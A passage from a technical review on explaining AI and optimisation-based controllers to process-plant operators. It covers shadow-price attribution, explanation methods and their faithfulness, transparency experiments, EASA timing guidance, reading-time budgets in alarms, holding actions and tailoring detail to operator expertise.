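where the sum runs over the free movable variables i, c_i is the cost of moving variable i by one unit, and the matrix G contains the effect of each free variable on each variable that is at its limit. Each term is the contribution of one movable variable. The reactor has only one term. If a percentage point of feed earns €100 an hour and heats the reactor by 0.59 °C when the valve can't open further, one more degree of allowed temperature would be worth 100 / 0.59, or about €170 an hour.

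When several limits are active, an assignment algorithm gives each one its own movable variable. This makes the explanation readable but leaves out the other variables' contributions. In Siang and O'Connor's two-variable example, the shadow price of the second limit is 1.95, of which 1.02 comes from the first movable variable and 0.94 from the second. The algorithm pairs that limit with the second variable because the first is needed for another limit. An operator who read only the pair would miss the first variable's contribution, which is just over half of the shadow price.

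The largest shadow price is not necessarily the main reason for an action, because shadow prices depend on the units of measurement. Raising the reactor's valve limit by one percentage point would be worth about €16 an hour, a tenth of what a degree is worth. If the plant measured temperature in tenths of a degree, the two shadow prices would be almost equal. For this reason, Siang and O'Connor scale the contributions before comparing them.

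The LP stage looks at a single moment and so cannot explain a feed cut at 10:00 for something that will happen at noon. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, tackle actions that depend on forecasts. Their method works as follows:

1. It collects the active constraints and their multipliers, which is another name for shadow prices.
2. It solves the control problem again without the action, to see whether a limit would be broken later.
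3. It follows cause and effect through a map of the process that experts have drawn, and compares the case with patterns in past data.
4. It tries out possible reasons in a fixed order, starting with safety limits and ending with economics and past habits. The first one with support becomes the main reason.
5. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the result into sentences.

In one example, the heating in a greenhouse comes on at 05:30. LIME, a widely used method that scores how much each input influenced an output, attributes this to the cold inside and outside. The new method adds that without heating, the greenhouse would fall to 17.5 °C later that morning, below its lower limit of 18 °C. An operator can check the second explanation against the weather forecast.

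Naagarajan and colleagues tested the method on 176 cases from a greenhouse, a building and the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 on how well it agreed with reasons that people had written.

| Method | Greenhouse | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| New method without past patterns | 0.32 | 0.42 |
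| LIME | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| SHAP, another input-scoring method | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The advantage is much smaller on the chemical process, where leaving out the past patterns helped slightly. The reported score is about 0.88 after two to three days of adjusting thresholds to a particular plant, so the uncalibrated version is not ready for a control room. Experts rated the explanations 3.4 out of 5 for clarity and 3.1 for usefulness, but often disagreed with each other. Tests with working operators are left for future work.

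Because the order of reasons is fixed, the explanation will lead with safety whenever a safety limit and a profit motive both contribute to an action, and operators are less likely to question an action that they believe protects the plant.

### Explaining a learned controller

A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no list of active constraints to read, and Naagarajan and colleagues say that their method does not yet apply to such controllers. Developers instead probe them by changing their inputs and observing their outputs.

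Feature importance divides the credit for an action among the inputs. SHAP does this with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each input over every possible order. Suppose a learned controller sets a valve to 51% on a typical day. With warmer water alone it sets the valve to 55%, with a higher feed alone to 54%, and with both to 60%. Warmer water adds 4 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 5. The higher feed adds 3 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is 4. Together they account for the 9 points between 51% and 60%.

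The operator learns which measurements led the controller to move the valve, but not what the move was meant to achieve. The share attributed to each measurement also depends on what the developers chose as a typical day. Skraaning and colleagues note that such methods were originally tools for AI developers, who want to find faults in a model and have time to study a chart.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines several such methods in a chat interface. It uses five copies of a language model. One reads the user's question and picks a method, another words the answer, and the other three write, check and repair any program code the answer requires. The paper tests the system on a simulation of four connected water tanks, whose levels a learned controller regulates with two pumps.

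Besides feature importance, the system can show the expected outcome of an action by splitting the controller's total expected reward into its parts. The reactor's reward, for example, has one part for staying near 80 °C and another for saving water. If opening the valve improves the temperature part by 12 and worsens the water part by 3, the controller is using more water to cool the reactor, which an operator watching for fouling needs to know.

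The system can also answer questions such as "what if the controller were more cautious?" It replaces the controller's actions a with smoother ones:

a_new(t) = a_new(t−1) + α · (a(t) − a_new(t−1))

where α below 1 means more cautious. If the controller moved the valve from 51% to 60% at once and held it there, a version with α = 0.5 would go to 55.5% and then to 57.8%. A simulator shows how the tanks, or the reactor, would have fared.

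With GPT-4.1, the system matched users' questions to the right method 96.7% of the time, though the right method can still give a false answer. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1, so matching questions to methods is unlikely to remain the bottleneck.

Developers can avoid much of this work by making the controller readable from the start. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers in an operating recipe and in the simple controllers that carry it out. For the reactor, a recipe might include the rule "when the valve passes 85%, lower the feed by 2 points an hour", and training would choose the 85 and the 2. Operators could then read the rule itself as the explanation. The method needs less data than ordinary reinforcement learning and handles limits better, but it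 can only find strategies that the recipe can express, so it might never have produced the unexpected valve moves that made operators at Yokkaichi nervous.

### Explanations that are plausible but false

Suppose that a learned controller cuts the feed at 10:00 on the same morning because the valve has passed 75%. In training, trouble often followed when the valve was far open, so the controller reduces the feed whenever the valve passes that point. It does not receive the other unit's schedule. A language model nevertheless explains the cut by saying that the cooling water will be warmer at noon. The physics is right, and the operator has no reason to doubt the explanation.

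The explanation is invalid, although the action happens to be sensible. The error matters the next day, when no start-up is due and the controller cuts the feed again. An operator who believed the explanation would wrongly conclude that a start-up was coming, or that the controller had broken down.

An engineer can test an explanation by changing the supposed reason and rerunning the calculation. With MPC, for example, they can set the forecast water temperature to 20 °C. If the planned feed returns to 100%, the forecast was the reason. With the learned controller, changing the schedule would have no effect, but changing the valve reading to 70% would stop the cut.

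Such tests can fail in two ways. If two reasons are each sufficient, such as warm water and a full product tank, removing either one alone doesn't change the action, and the test wrongly indicates that neither mattered. A learned controller may also react strangely to an artificial combination of inputs that never occurred in its training, such as a badly fouled cooler with a half-closed valve. Its reaction then reveals little about how it chose the real action.

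Naagarajan and colleagues report that their method scores only 0.09 on faithfulness for the chemical process, while a simpler method scores almost 1. These scores need careful reading because faithfulness here measures how closely an explanation repeats the information supplied with the case. A method that copied the sensor readings back to the operator would score well, whatever the controller had calculated. They also solve the control problem repeatedly, which is a better check of validity because it tests the controller's own calculation.

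A forecast in an explanation of a learned controller's action may not come from the controller. *TalkToAgent*, for example, produces its forecast by running a simulator forward, and the controller may have made no forecast. The simulator's forecast is still useful as a prediction of what will happen, but it is misleading to present it as the reason for the action.

An explanation can also match the controller's calculation and still be wrong about the plant. An MPC model fitted to the clean cooler would forecast that the valve needs to open only to 50% after noon, and would keep the feed at 100%. "No feed cut is needed, because enough cooling is available" would describe that calculation accurately. But the same model implies that the valve should be at 40% now, and the operator can see that it is at 80%. A good explanation therefore includes the present values the model expects, next to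 the measured ones. Naagarajan and colleagues name misleading explanations during sensor faults as a risk of their method.

Because EXP-17 has no suggested means of compliance, a developer has to decide what evidence of validity is enough. That evidence matters more when a fluent language model generates the explanation, because a wrong reason can read as convincingly as a right one.

### Do transparent displays help?

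The best-known design model for transparency comes from Jessie Chen and colleagues, who developed it for military systems. It has three levels of information: the system's current actions and goals, its reasoning, and its predictions, including their uncertainty. According to the model, people should perform better and understand more as a display adds levels.

Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments up to 2020 and found the support for the model unconvincing. Task performance rose with the number of levels in some experiments but not in others, and effects on workload were mostly weak. Several studies reported no measurements of situation awareness, and where it improved, the effects were small. The displays also differed so much that the same piece of information could belong to one level in one experiment and another in the next, which makes the model hard to confirm or refute.

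Nuclear control rooms provide a more realistic test. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed operating crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the control of a whole plant. In two of them, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of automation that works on individual components, such as controllers, interlocks and protective functions. In the other, automation carried out whole procedures, and crews showed no such benefit from separate displays of what it was doing.

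Skraaning and Jamieson advise against assuming that transparency will help with automation that acts as an agent. It is unclear from the experiments why transparency failed to help, because both the automation's task and the way the crew saw it changed, and a separate display takes attention away from the plant. Finding no benefit in one experiment is also weaker evidence than demonstrating harm.

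An AI controller that adjusts a single cooling valve resembles the component-level automation, and a marker on the valve's symbol might be all the transparency it needs. One that reduces the feed two hours ahead because of another unit's schedule is closer to the automation that carried out procedures. The coordinated agents at Fadhili probably belong in that second group, so the favourable results should not be counted as evidence for displays there.

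Ships' navigators benefited from seeing an agent's reasoning, in an experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*). They showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations, along with the output of a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

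More transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. It also offset the effect of complicated traffic on how well navigators understood the system's reasoning. However, the task was to interpret what the system presented, and people can answer more questions about a system's reasoning when the screen shows it. The task did not test whether navigators would also have stopped a bad manoeuvre.

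When the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and what it was about to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful with such displays where time is critical.

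## How much explanation fits in the time available

An operator responding to an alarm is less likely to have the extra time that the navigators needed, because the operator has to read, decide and act within the allowable response time. A longer explanation leaves less time to act.

### From minutes to words

In the example plant, the operator has 7 minutes after the 95 °C alarm in which to cut the feed. Suppose that noticing the alarm takes 1 minute, checking the readings 2 minutes and carrying out the cut 1.5 minutes. The time left to read an explanation, understand it and decide is

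t_explain = t_allowed − t_notice − t_check − t_act = 7 − 1 − 2 − 1.5 = 2.5 minutes

The earlier 5-minute estimate for the whole response included half a minute for working out the cause. The other 2 minutes were the operator's margin. A long explanation uses up that margin, which also has to cover a slow start or a sticking valve.

Adults typically read English non-fiction silently at about 240 words a minute. At that speed, an operator who did nothing else could read 600 words in 2.5 minutes. Under more realistic assumptions, the operator could read far fewer.

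| Assumption, each added to those above it | Minutes for reading | Words a minute | Words that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator only reads | 2.5 | 240 | 600 |
| Deciding takes 1 minute | 1.5 | 240 | 360 |
| Stress and technical text halve the reading speed | 1.5 | 120 | 180 |
| Another alarm takes up 1 minute | 0.5 | 120 | 60 |

The speed of 240 words a minute is for people reading ordinary prose with nothing else to do. An operator's text contains instrument names and numbers that the operator has to compare with the screen. Stress makes this harder. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) summarises research in which stress from time pressure narrowed people's attention, reduced their working memory and led them to use less of the available information. An operator in that state may have to read a sentence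 twice. The halved speed in the table is an assumption, which a plant could replace by timing its own operators in a simulator.

Parallel tasks limit how much an operator can read more than slow reading does. In an alarm flood, a new alarm arrives at least every minute or so, and two alarms that each take a minute to handle would leave no time to read an explanation. A spoken explanation would leave the operator's eyes free for the process graphics. But at 0.3 seconds a word, 60 words take 18 seconds to say, and the operator can't skip to the part that matters.

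A slightly faster fault also leaves no time for an explanation. If the reactor heats by 2 °C a minute instead of 1.5 °C, the operator has 4.5 minutes and needs all of it to notice, check and act. The same happens if the heating starts at 1.5 °C a minute and doubles halfway to the shutdown temperature. So an explanation that suits the average fault will be too long for some faults that the operator could have handled without it.

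A good explanation can also save time. If it directs the operator to the one reading worth checking and cuts the checking from 2 minutes to 1, the minute saved is enough to read 120 words even at the slower speed. A list of the ten inputs that most influenced the controller would probably make checking take longer, because it gives the operator ten things to check.

### When EASA wants explanations to appear

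*In Terms of Explainability* describes timing with a simple notation. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) compares the time of the explanation, t_E, with the time of the event it explains, t_X. The explanation comes before the event if t_E < t_X, during it if the two are equal, and after it if t_E > t_X. For an operator who may have to intervene, coming before the event is not enough. The explanation also has to appear early enough that

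t_E + t_read + t_decide + t_act ≤ t_allowed

In the reactor example, reading 60 words at the slower speed takes half a minute, deciding takes 1 minute, and acting takes 1.5 minutes. The explanation has to be on the screen within 4 minutes of the alarm.

Under EASA's objective EXP-15, the developer should define during design when explanations will be available, taking into account how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the explanation affects the operation. Under EXP-16, the system should give users an explanation, or more detail on one, when they request it.

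The earliest explanation comes in training, when users learn how the system works and can later use that knowledge to interpret what it does. EASA calls this "latent" explainability. An operator who knows that the reactor's controller lowers the feed whenever the cooling valve nears its limit can explain a feed cut without reading anything. The plant could also brief operators on its own settings, such as the 90% limit on the valve. Training uses none of the 7 minutes, but it covers only behaviour that the instructors knew about. Retraining the controller may also make the operators' knowledge out of date.

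During operation, EASA distinguishes three moments:

- **Before an action**, users should receive information if the result will affect how they conduct the operation. EASA's example is an AI system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear, which changes how the aircraft performs. Advance notice also avoids startling the crew.
- **During an action**, they should receive strategic information, meaning information about long-term effects. The more an action concerns the next few moments, the more its explanation belongs before it.
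- **After an action**, an explanation can rebuild the user's situation awareness, support trust or answer a request.

EASA includes time-critical situations among its examples of explanation after the event, and considers a real-time explanation neither necessary nor helpful in them. This is in tension with its objective EXP-13, on level of detail, where EASA expects users in time-critical situations to need concise explanations to follow what the system is doing.

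Other guidance supports shortening explanations rather than dropping them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which covers nuclear and other sites, recommends less detail in an emergency, so that operators do not lose time reading when they need to avert the danger. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of 105 studies, suggests that some time-critical systems may need to explain themselves continuously. This makes sense if operators follow the explanations before an emergency and so already understand the situation when it starts.

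Whether a real-time explanation is worth the time depends partly on what happens if the operator runs out of it. In the earlier decision request, where the chance of a real cooling failure is 80%, cutting the feed costs 10 hours of production and missing a real failure costs 100. An operator who accepts the cut at once always loses 10 hours. Suppose that an operator who reads the explanation always identifies a broken sensor, but misses the deadline in a share m of real failures. If the controller waits for approval, the average loss is

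0.8 · [10·(1 − m) + 100·m] = 8 + 72·m

This is below 10 only if m is less than about 2.8%. So under approval, reading the explanation does more harm than good if it makes the operator late in even one real failure in 30. If the controller instead cuts the feed when the deadline passes, an operator who reads too slowly loses the same 10 hours as one who accepted at once, so the explanation can only help. EASA's view fits the approval design much better than this one.

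That view comes from Issue 02, and it is unclear from published accounts whether Proposed Issue 03 retains it. In a summary from September 2026, EASA asks for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes Proposed Issue 03 as still calling for the right information at the right moment. Neither source mentions time-critical situations. The question matters more now because Proposed Issue 03 also covers people who oversee a system remotely and intervene only when it alerts them. When an alert comes, they have little idea of what has been happening, so that is when they most need an explanation, but they may have very little time to read it.

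### The argument for explaining at the moment of decision

Supporters of real-time explanations expect them to help operators catch the system's errors. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. The explanation leaves the operator enough time to read it and act.
2. The operator reads it before following the recommendation.
3. The explanation contains something that differs when the system is wrong.
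4. The operator recognises that difference as a sign of an error.
5. The operator refuses the recommendation and does something better.

If each of these five conditions holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones hold, the operator catches 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the errors. If the operator has time to read only half of the explanations, the figure drops to 33%.

#### Enough time

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether a more transparent display makes up for a shorter deadline. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for a mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. At 240 words a minute, a person could read 100 words in 25 seconds or 48 words in 12.

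Participants used the advice more accurately when the display was more transparent. When they had 12 seconds instead of 25, they used it less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency did not reduce the harm from time pressure. In an invented example, transparency might raise accuracy from 75% to 85% at 25 seconds and from 65% to 75% at 12 seconds. The more transparent display would add 10 points at either deadline, but participants would still lose 10 points when the deadline was shorter. The experiment therefore supports showing some information under time pressure, contrary to EASA's view, but gives no reason to expect that a better display would reduce the loss from a shorter deadline.

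#### Reading before following

Swaroop and colleagues asked people to act as doctors for sick aliens. Participants had to work out the right medicine for each alien from its own set of rules. One group saw an AI recommendation and a short explanation before deciding. A second group made a first decision alone and then saw the same help. A third had no AI help, and a fourth had a random mix of these three conditions.

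In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, those who saw the AI's answer first were quicker than the other groups but also showed more *over-reliance*, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. The researchers did not find this pattern without time pressure. Over-reliance occurred even though every recommendation came with an on-screen explanation. Because no one worked without explanations, the experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse without them.

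In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked under time pressure that was switched on and off every 5 minutes. Once participants had worked under pressure, their behaviour changed little when the timer disappeared. If operators react the same way, a crew that has just been through an alarm flood may keep accepting proposals too quickly after the alarms stop. Participants solved the alien puzzles in a single session, so the result doesn't show that the effect occurs in control rooms, but it is a reason to look for it in a simulator.

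People also differed consistently in how much they over-relied on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues could predict participants' over-reliance in the second half of a session from their behaviour in the first. In the group with mixed help, only participants who did not tend to over-rely were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without help.

*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) measured how thoroughly people check. Participants searched for letters hidden in a simulated medical image and had to move a mouse over each area to inspect it, so the researchers could record where they looked. Participants searched less under time pressure, and also when they had a highly reliable aid.

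Time pressure reduced accuracy among people who worked without the aid, but not among those who had it. But participants with the aid did worse than the aid alone at every deadline, so they must have rejected more of its correct answers than they corrected wrong ones. This is only a limited warning for control rooms, because the image contained everything relevant to the task. A reactor operator may know something the controller can't measure, such as that a technician is working on the sensor.

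In another experiment by the same researchers, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each X-ray image of luggage. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that time pressure affected performance even with an aid, and that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. A reliable aid therefore does not always cancel the effect of a short deadline.

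Salatino and colleagues looked for over-reliance among 36 military cadets and officers, who played drone operators and had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions with AI advice (69 against 75) and with the shorter deadline (71 against 73). The researchers suggest that time pressure may lead to over-reliance, but the only effect they report on the decisions came from the type of scenario. The study therefore doesn't show that participants followed bad advice more often.

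#### Something that differs when the system is wrong

An explanation can be accurate and quick to read but still not help an operator catch an error. For example, "Cut the feed, because the reactor is at 95 °C and heating by 1.5 °C a minute" would read the same whether the cooling had failed or the temperature sensor was broken. Adding "the second thermometer reads 80 °C" takes only six more words and helps the operator tell the two cases apart.

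Explanations may even make errors harder to notice. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, cite two studies in which this happened and attribute the effect to a bias towards trusting automation.

Operators also need some expertise to recognise the discrepancy, but comparing two thermometers directly requires little. The comparison helps only if they can act on what they find. An operator who doubts the diagnosis may see no option except to cut the feed completely or leave it running, and may cut it anyway because waiting is too dangerous.

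#### When people have time to review

Kraft and colleagues tested explanations on a task without an emergency deadline. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings in recordings of sleeping patients. They worked alone, with an AI that gave only its answers, or with an AI that also showed its confidence and which signals had influenced it. They got the AI's help either from the start or afterwards, to check work they had already done.

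When the professionals used the AI as a later check, adding explanations improved their median accuracy on individual events by about 30%. Both the explanations and the later check took extra time. Using the AI from the start was faster, and most participants preferred it. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

Eight people are a small sample, but they were practising professionals doing their normal kind of work. The result suggests that explanations can improve accuracy when people have time to examine them. A plant would also face a conflict, because the arrangement users liked best was not the one in which explanations helped most.

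#### When people and the system act together

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations in a fast cooperative game. Thirty-eight people made soup with a learned agent in a virtual kitchen over four sessions. Some read messages about what the agent was doing, such as fetching an onion, some heard the messages, and some received none. In a pilot test, messages at every step had come too often to understand, so the researchers limited them to moments that mattered for coordination.

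The messages did not significantly improve performance, although players who received them tended to improve faster. With about 13 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than one standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Spoken messages, but not text, significantly weakened players' sense of a bond with the agent. The researchers suspect that a voice leads people to expect a partner who plans and cooperates, whereas this agent only reacted to the current situation.

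The messages described the agent's current task without giving a reason for it, so they were closer to a status display than to an explanation of why a controller would cut the feed. The experiment doesn't support adding a running commentary to a fast task, but it didn't test whether a reason would help someone judge a single important decision.

### Four ways to fit an explanation in

Designers can shorten what the operator reads during an emergency, move the reading to another time, or make the emergency develop more slowly. The table shows four designs applied to the reactor, assuming a reading speed of 120 words a minute and 1 minute for the decision.

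| Design | When the operator reads | Words that fit | Which decision it can improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line first, detail on request | Within 7 minutes of the alarm | 180 | This one |
| Explanation in advance | Before the fault | No fixed limit | This one, if somebody foresaw the fault |
| Review afterwards | After the event | No fixed limit | The next one |
| Holding action | Within 21 minutes of the alarm | 1,860 | This one |

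None of the experiments above compared all four. But the four can be used together, and their weaknesses differ enough that a plant has good reason to combine them.

#### One line first, detail on request

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered design for air traffic controllers at Alicante airport in Spain. An AI assistant proposes the order in which aircraft should use the runway. The designers started from an existing scheme with six levels of information, which take from about 10 seconds to more than an hour to absorb, and reduced it to four levels with much shorter times.

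| Level | What the controller sees | Intended time to absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The proposed change and its main reason | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps that led to the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes, for use after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

In early consultations, controllers said that at busy times they might need only the proposed order and a brief explanation. The usual explanation for an aircraft's place in the order is the time it is predicted to use the runway. This explanation is short, and a controller can compare it with what the aircraft is doing. Clicking on the aircraft's number opens the third level. The times are design targets, which Venditti and colleagues had so far checked only in early sessions with simple prototypes.

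For the reactor, the first layer could be "Cut the feed? Cooling has probably failed. Compare the second thermometer." Those 11 words take about 3 seconds to read at normal speed and 6 at half speed. A button could open the temperature trends, the estimated probability and the cost of each option, which would meet EXP-16's request for more detail.

Operators are least likely to open the lower layers when they are busiest. If the evidence of a broken sensor is two clicks away, an operator in an alarm flood probably won't see it. The first layer should therefore contain whatever is most likely to change the operator's decision, even if a different fact influenced the controller more.

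#### Explanation in advance

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a system that explains a ship's avoidance manoeuvre before it starts, because the supervisor needs time to process the explanation before responding. The software works as follows:

1. It predicts where the ship and the vessels around it will be 5 seconds later.
2. It runs the collision-avoidance planner on that predicted situation.
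3. It repeats both steps, looking further ahead each time, until the planner would change course or speed or until the predictions become too unreliable.
4. If it finds such a change, it works out an alternative route and explains why the planner prefers its own.

A plant could do the same with its controller. In the earlier example, the reactor's controller started lowering the feed at 10:00 because another unit's start-up was due to warm the cooling water at noon. If the start-up was already on the schedule at 08:00, a simulation could have predicted the feed cut then. The operator would have had two hours to phone the other unit, and could have read several pages of explanation if necessary.

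A sudden cooling failure gives no such notice, but the operator can still get an explanation beforehand, as a plan. At the start of the shift, the operator could read that the controller will propose a feed cut if the reactor reaches 95 °C, and that the second thermometer shows whether the reading is real. For that shift, the plan updates the latent explanation that EASA expects from training. It works only if somebody foresaw the fault and the operator remembers the plan some hours later.

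Advance explanations can also become nuisance messages if the operator receives one for each possible future action, because a controller has far more of these than actual actions. The ship software limits the number by explaining only when the planner first departs from the current course. For the reactor, a sensible trigger would be the first predicted move too large to count as routine.

#### Review afterwards

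After the reactor is safe, the operator has time to read the full reasoning behind a feed cut. People can also use evidence that nobody had during the event. If a technician finds that the sensor was broken, the crew can check whether the explanation gave any sign of it, and engineers can change what the first line contains.

The explanation should use the measurements and forecasts the controller had at the time. A language model that writes the account the next morning, with the technician's report among its inputs, could easily give reasons the controller did not have. The plant therefore has to store the controller's inputs and calculations at the time of each important action.

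The sleep study shows why a later check can be valuable, but the professionals in it could still correct their marks during the review. An operator can't undo a feed cut that has already lost 10 hours of production, so a review in a plant improves the next decision. The closest equivalent for the current decision is to ask operators for their own diagnosis before they see the system's proposal. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which this order reduced over-reliance, and suggest using it to slow down people who tend to accept too much. It takes longer, so it is better suited to decisions where operators have half an hour than to those where they have 7 minutes.

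#### A holding action

A holding action is a limited step that makes the situation safer for a while without settling the decision. Suppose the reactor's controller lowers the feed by a fifth as soon as the 95 °C alarm sounds, which slows the heating from 1.5 °C to 0.5 °C a minute. The process takes 3 minutes to respond, and in that time the reactor reaches 99.5 °C. The remaining 10.5 degrees to the shutdown temperature then take 21 minutes, so the reactor would reach it 24 minutes after the alarm.

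A full feed cut also takes 3 minutes to work, so the operator has to make it within 21 minutes of the alarm, instead of the original 7. Noticing, checking and acting take 4.5 minutes, which leaves 16.5 minutes for the explanation and the decision, instead of 2.5. The holding action loses at most a fifth of the production over those 21 minutes, or about 4 minutes' worth, compared with 10 hours' worth for an unnecessary full cut.

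The experiments give more direct evidence for giving operators more time than for adding explanation. Participants in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment used advice more accurately with 25 seconds than with 12, whichever display they had. Swaroop and colleagues also cite research in which people given more time were less anchored to an AI's recommendation and drew more on their own knowledge.

A holding action loses little production, so the controller can take it on weak evidence. The prediction model with a 1% false-alarm rate gave about 100 false warnings in 69 days. If each of them triggered the reduced feed for the full 21 minutes, the plant would lose about 7 hours of production in total, which is less than it would lose from one unnecessary feed cut.

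EASA mentions users who pause the AI before it acts and then ask for an explanation. That works if nothing gets worse in the meantime. In the reactor, pausing the controller leaves the valve and the feed where they are while the temperature keeps rising, so the operator gains no time.

A holding action can also mislead the operator. Lowering the feed flattens the temperature curve, so a busy operator may conclude that the problem is over. The display should therefore count down to the new deadline. If nobody has answered by then, the controller needs a default action, as it did for the original 7-minute deadline.

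A smaller move isn't always safe either. In the earlier case where the supply tank was nearly full and its overflow line was blocked, cutting the feed by even a fifth would leave more liquid in the tank and could make it spill. Engineers have to check each holding action against faults and maintenance work that might occur at the same time, and operators need a way to disable it when work elsewhere in the plant makes it dangerous.

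## How much detail suits operators of different expertise

A trainee and an operator with 20 years' experience both have 7 minutes after the reactor's 95 °C alarm, but the same explanation won't help them equally. The trainee may need to be told why a dirty cooler uses more water. The experienced operator already knows that and only needs to know what is unusual today. It seems sensible to give them different *levels of detail*, meaning how much information an explanation contains and how technical it is. This requires knowing what each operator already understands, and length of service is a poor guide to that.

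### Three kinds of expertise

Process expertise is knowledge of how the plant behaves, such as how quickly the reactor heats up when cooling fails. Control expertise is knowledge of the automatic control loops, their limits and how they respond to a manual change. AI expertise is knowledge of how a learned model produces its output, what data it learned from, and what its scores and probabilities mean.

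| Kind of expertise | A question it helps to answer in the example plant |
|---|---|
| Process | Why does the valve open further as the cooler gets dirty? |
| Control | If I set the valve by hand, will the controller change the feed to compensate? |
| AI | If a model gives the valve position a high importance score, is the valve causing the problem? |

Operators build up process and control expertise at work, but few have had any reason to learn about AI. In a study by Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 14 control room operators at a copper mine and a pulp mill saw an AI model of their own process. The model only made forecasts, but most of the operators thought it adjusted the important variables by itself to get better results. A few thought it could act on the process directly, for example by changing the dose of chemicals.

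These operators work with automatic functions that calculate and deliver doses, and the researchers suspect that they expected the model to do the same. If so, their control expertise misled them about the AI. During an upset, an operator who believes a forecasting model is already correcting the problem may wait for it to finish.

A veteran can therefore be an expert on the reactor and a beginner with the software that forecasts its temperature. A display with a single setting from "novice" to "expert" would suit this person badly, because the expert setting would leave out what the forecast can and can't do, while the novice setting would explain things they already know, such as how a cooler works.

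### Recognition and the expertise reversal effect

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders decide under time pressure. In most of the accounts he gathered from interviews in the 1980s, the commander recognised the fire as a familiar type instead of comparing options. From this, the commander knew what to expect, which signs to watch, what was achievable and what usually worked. The commander then imagined taking the usual action, and changed or dropped it only if it seemed likely to fail. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

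An experienced reactor operator could work in the same way. A valve that has crept open to 80% over some weeks at a steady temperature looks like the familiar dirty cooler. But if the water is still leaving at 60 °C, rather than the 40 °C expected with a dirty cooler, something may be blocking the supply, so that the valve has had to open further to deliver the same flow. For this operator, the outlet temperature may be the most useful item in an explanation, because it can correct a wrong first impression. A trainee learns little from the same number without being told what it means.

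Operators rely on past experience to recognize patterns, but an AI controller can produce patterns that nobody has seen, such as the valve moves that made operators at Yokkaichi nervous. Experienced operators may need more explanation than usual at such moments, because they have strong expectations that the new patterns can contradict.

Extra explanation can sometimes get in the way of experienced operators. Slava Kalyuga, an education researcher, and colleagues found that guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who know more, which they called the *expertise reversal effect*. In one series of experiments, beginners training in the electrical trades learned better from wiring diagrams that included written explanations. After further training, the same people did better with the diagram alone. The researchers attribute this to the limits of working memory. The text helps beginners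 form a mental picture of the circuit, but experts already have one and must spend effort matching the text to it.

These experiments measured learning, and a control room display has a different purpose. Reading the extra detail also takes little time. Suppose that an explanation of the reactor includes 24 words on why less feed means less cooling. At 120 words a minute, they take 12 seconds to read. A trainee who would otherwise have puzzled over the valve for 2 minutes saves 108 seconds, while a veteran who already knows this loses 12. That loss hardly matters when the veteran has two hours to spare, but it takes up two-fifths of the time in an alarm flood that leaves half a minute for reading.

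### One valve move explained three ways

In the example, the controller lowers the feed in the morning, before another unit's start-up warms the cooling water at noon. The cooling valve closes from 80% at 10:00 to about 69% at 11:00, even though the cooler is dirty.

| Reader | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Trainee | The cooling valve is closing because the feed is falling. Less feed gives off less heat, so the reactor needs less cooling water. The controller is lowering the feed because the cooling water will get warmer at noon, and the valve could not open far enough to cool a full feed. The valve should be at about 69% at 11:00. If it is still above 75%, call the senior operator. |
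| Experienced operator | Feed down to 95% by noon, because the other unit's start-up will warm the water to 24 °C. Valve 61% before noon, 90% after. Phone the other unit to confirm the time. |
| Process engineer | Limit binding from 12:00: valve at most 90%. Feed ramp limit of 2.5 points an hour sets the 10:00 start. Inputs: forecast water temperature 24 °C (start-up 80% likely), heat transfer 80% of clean. Feed after noon 95.1%, or 96.6% with the valve limit at 100%. Value of relaxing the valve limit: about €16 an hour per point. |

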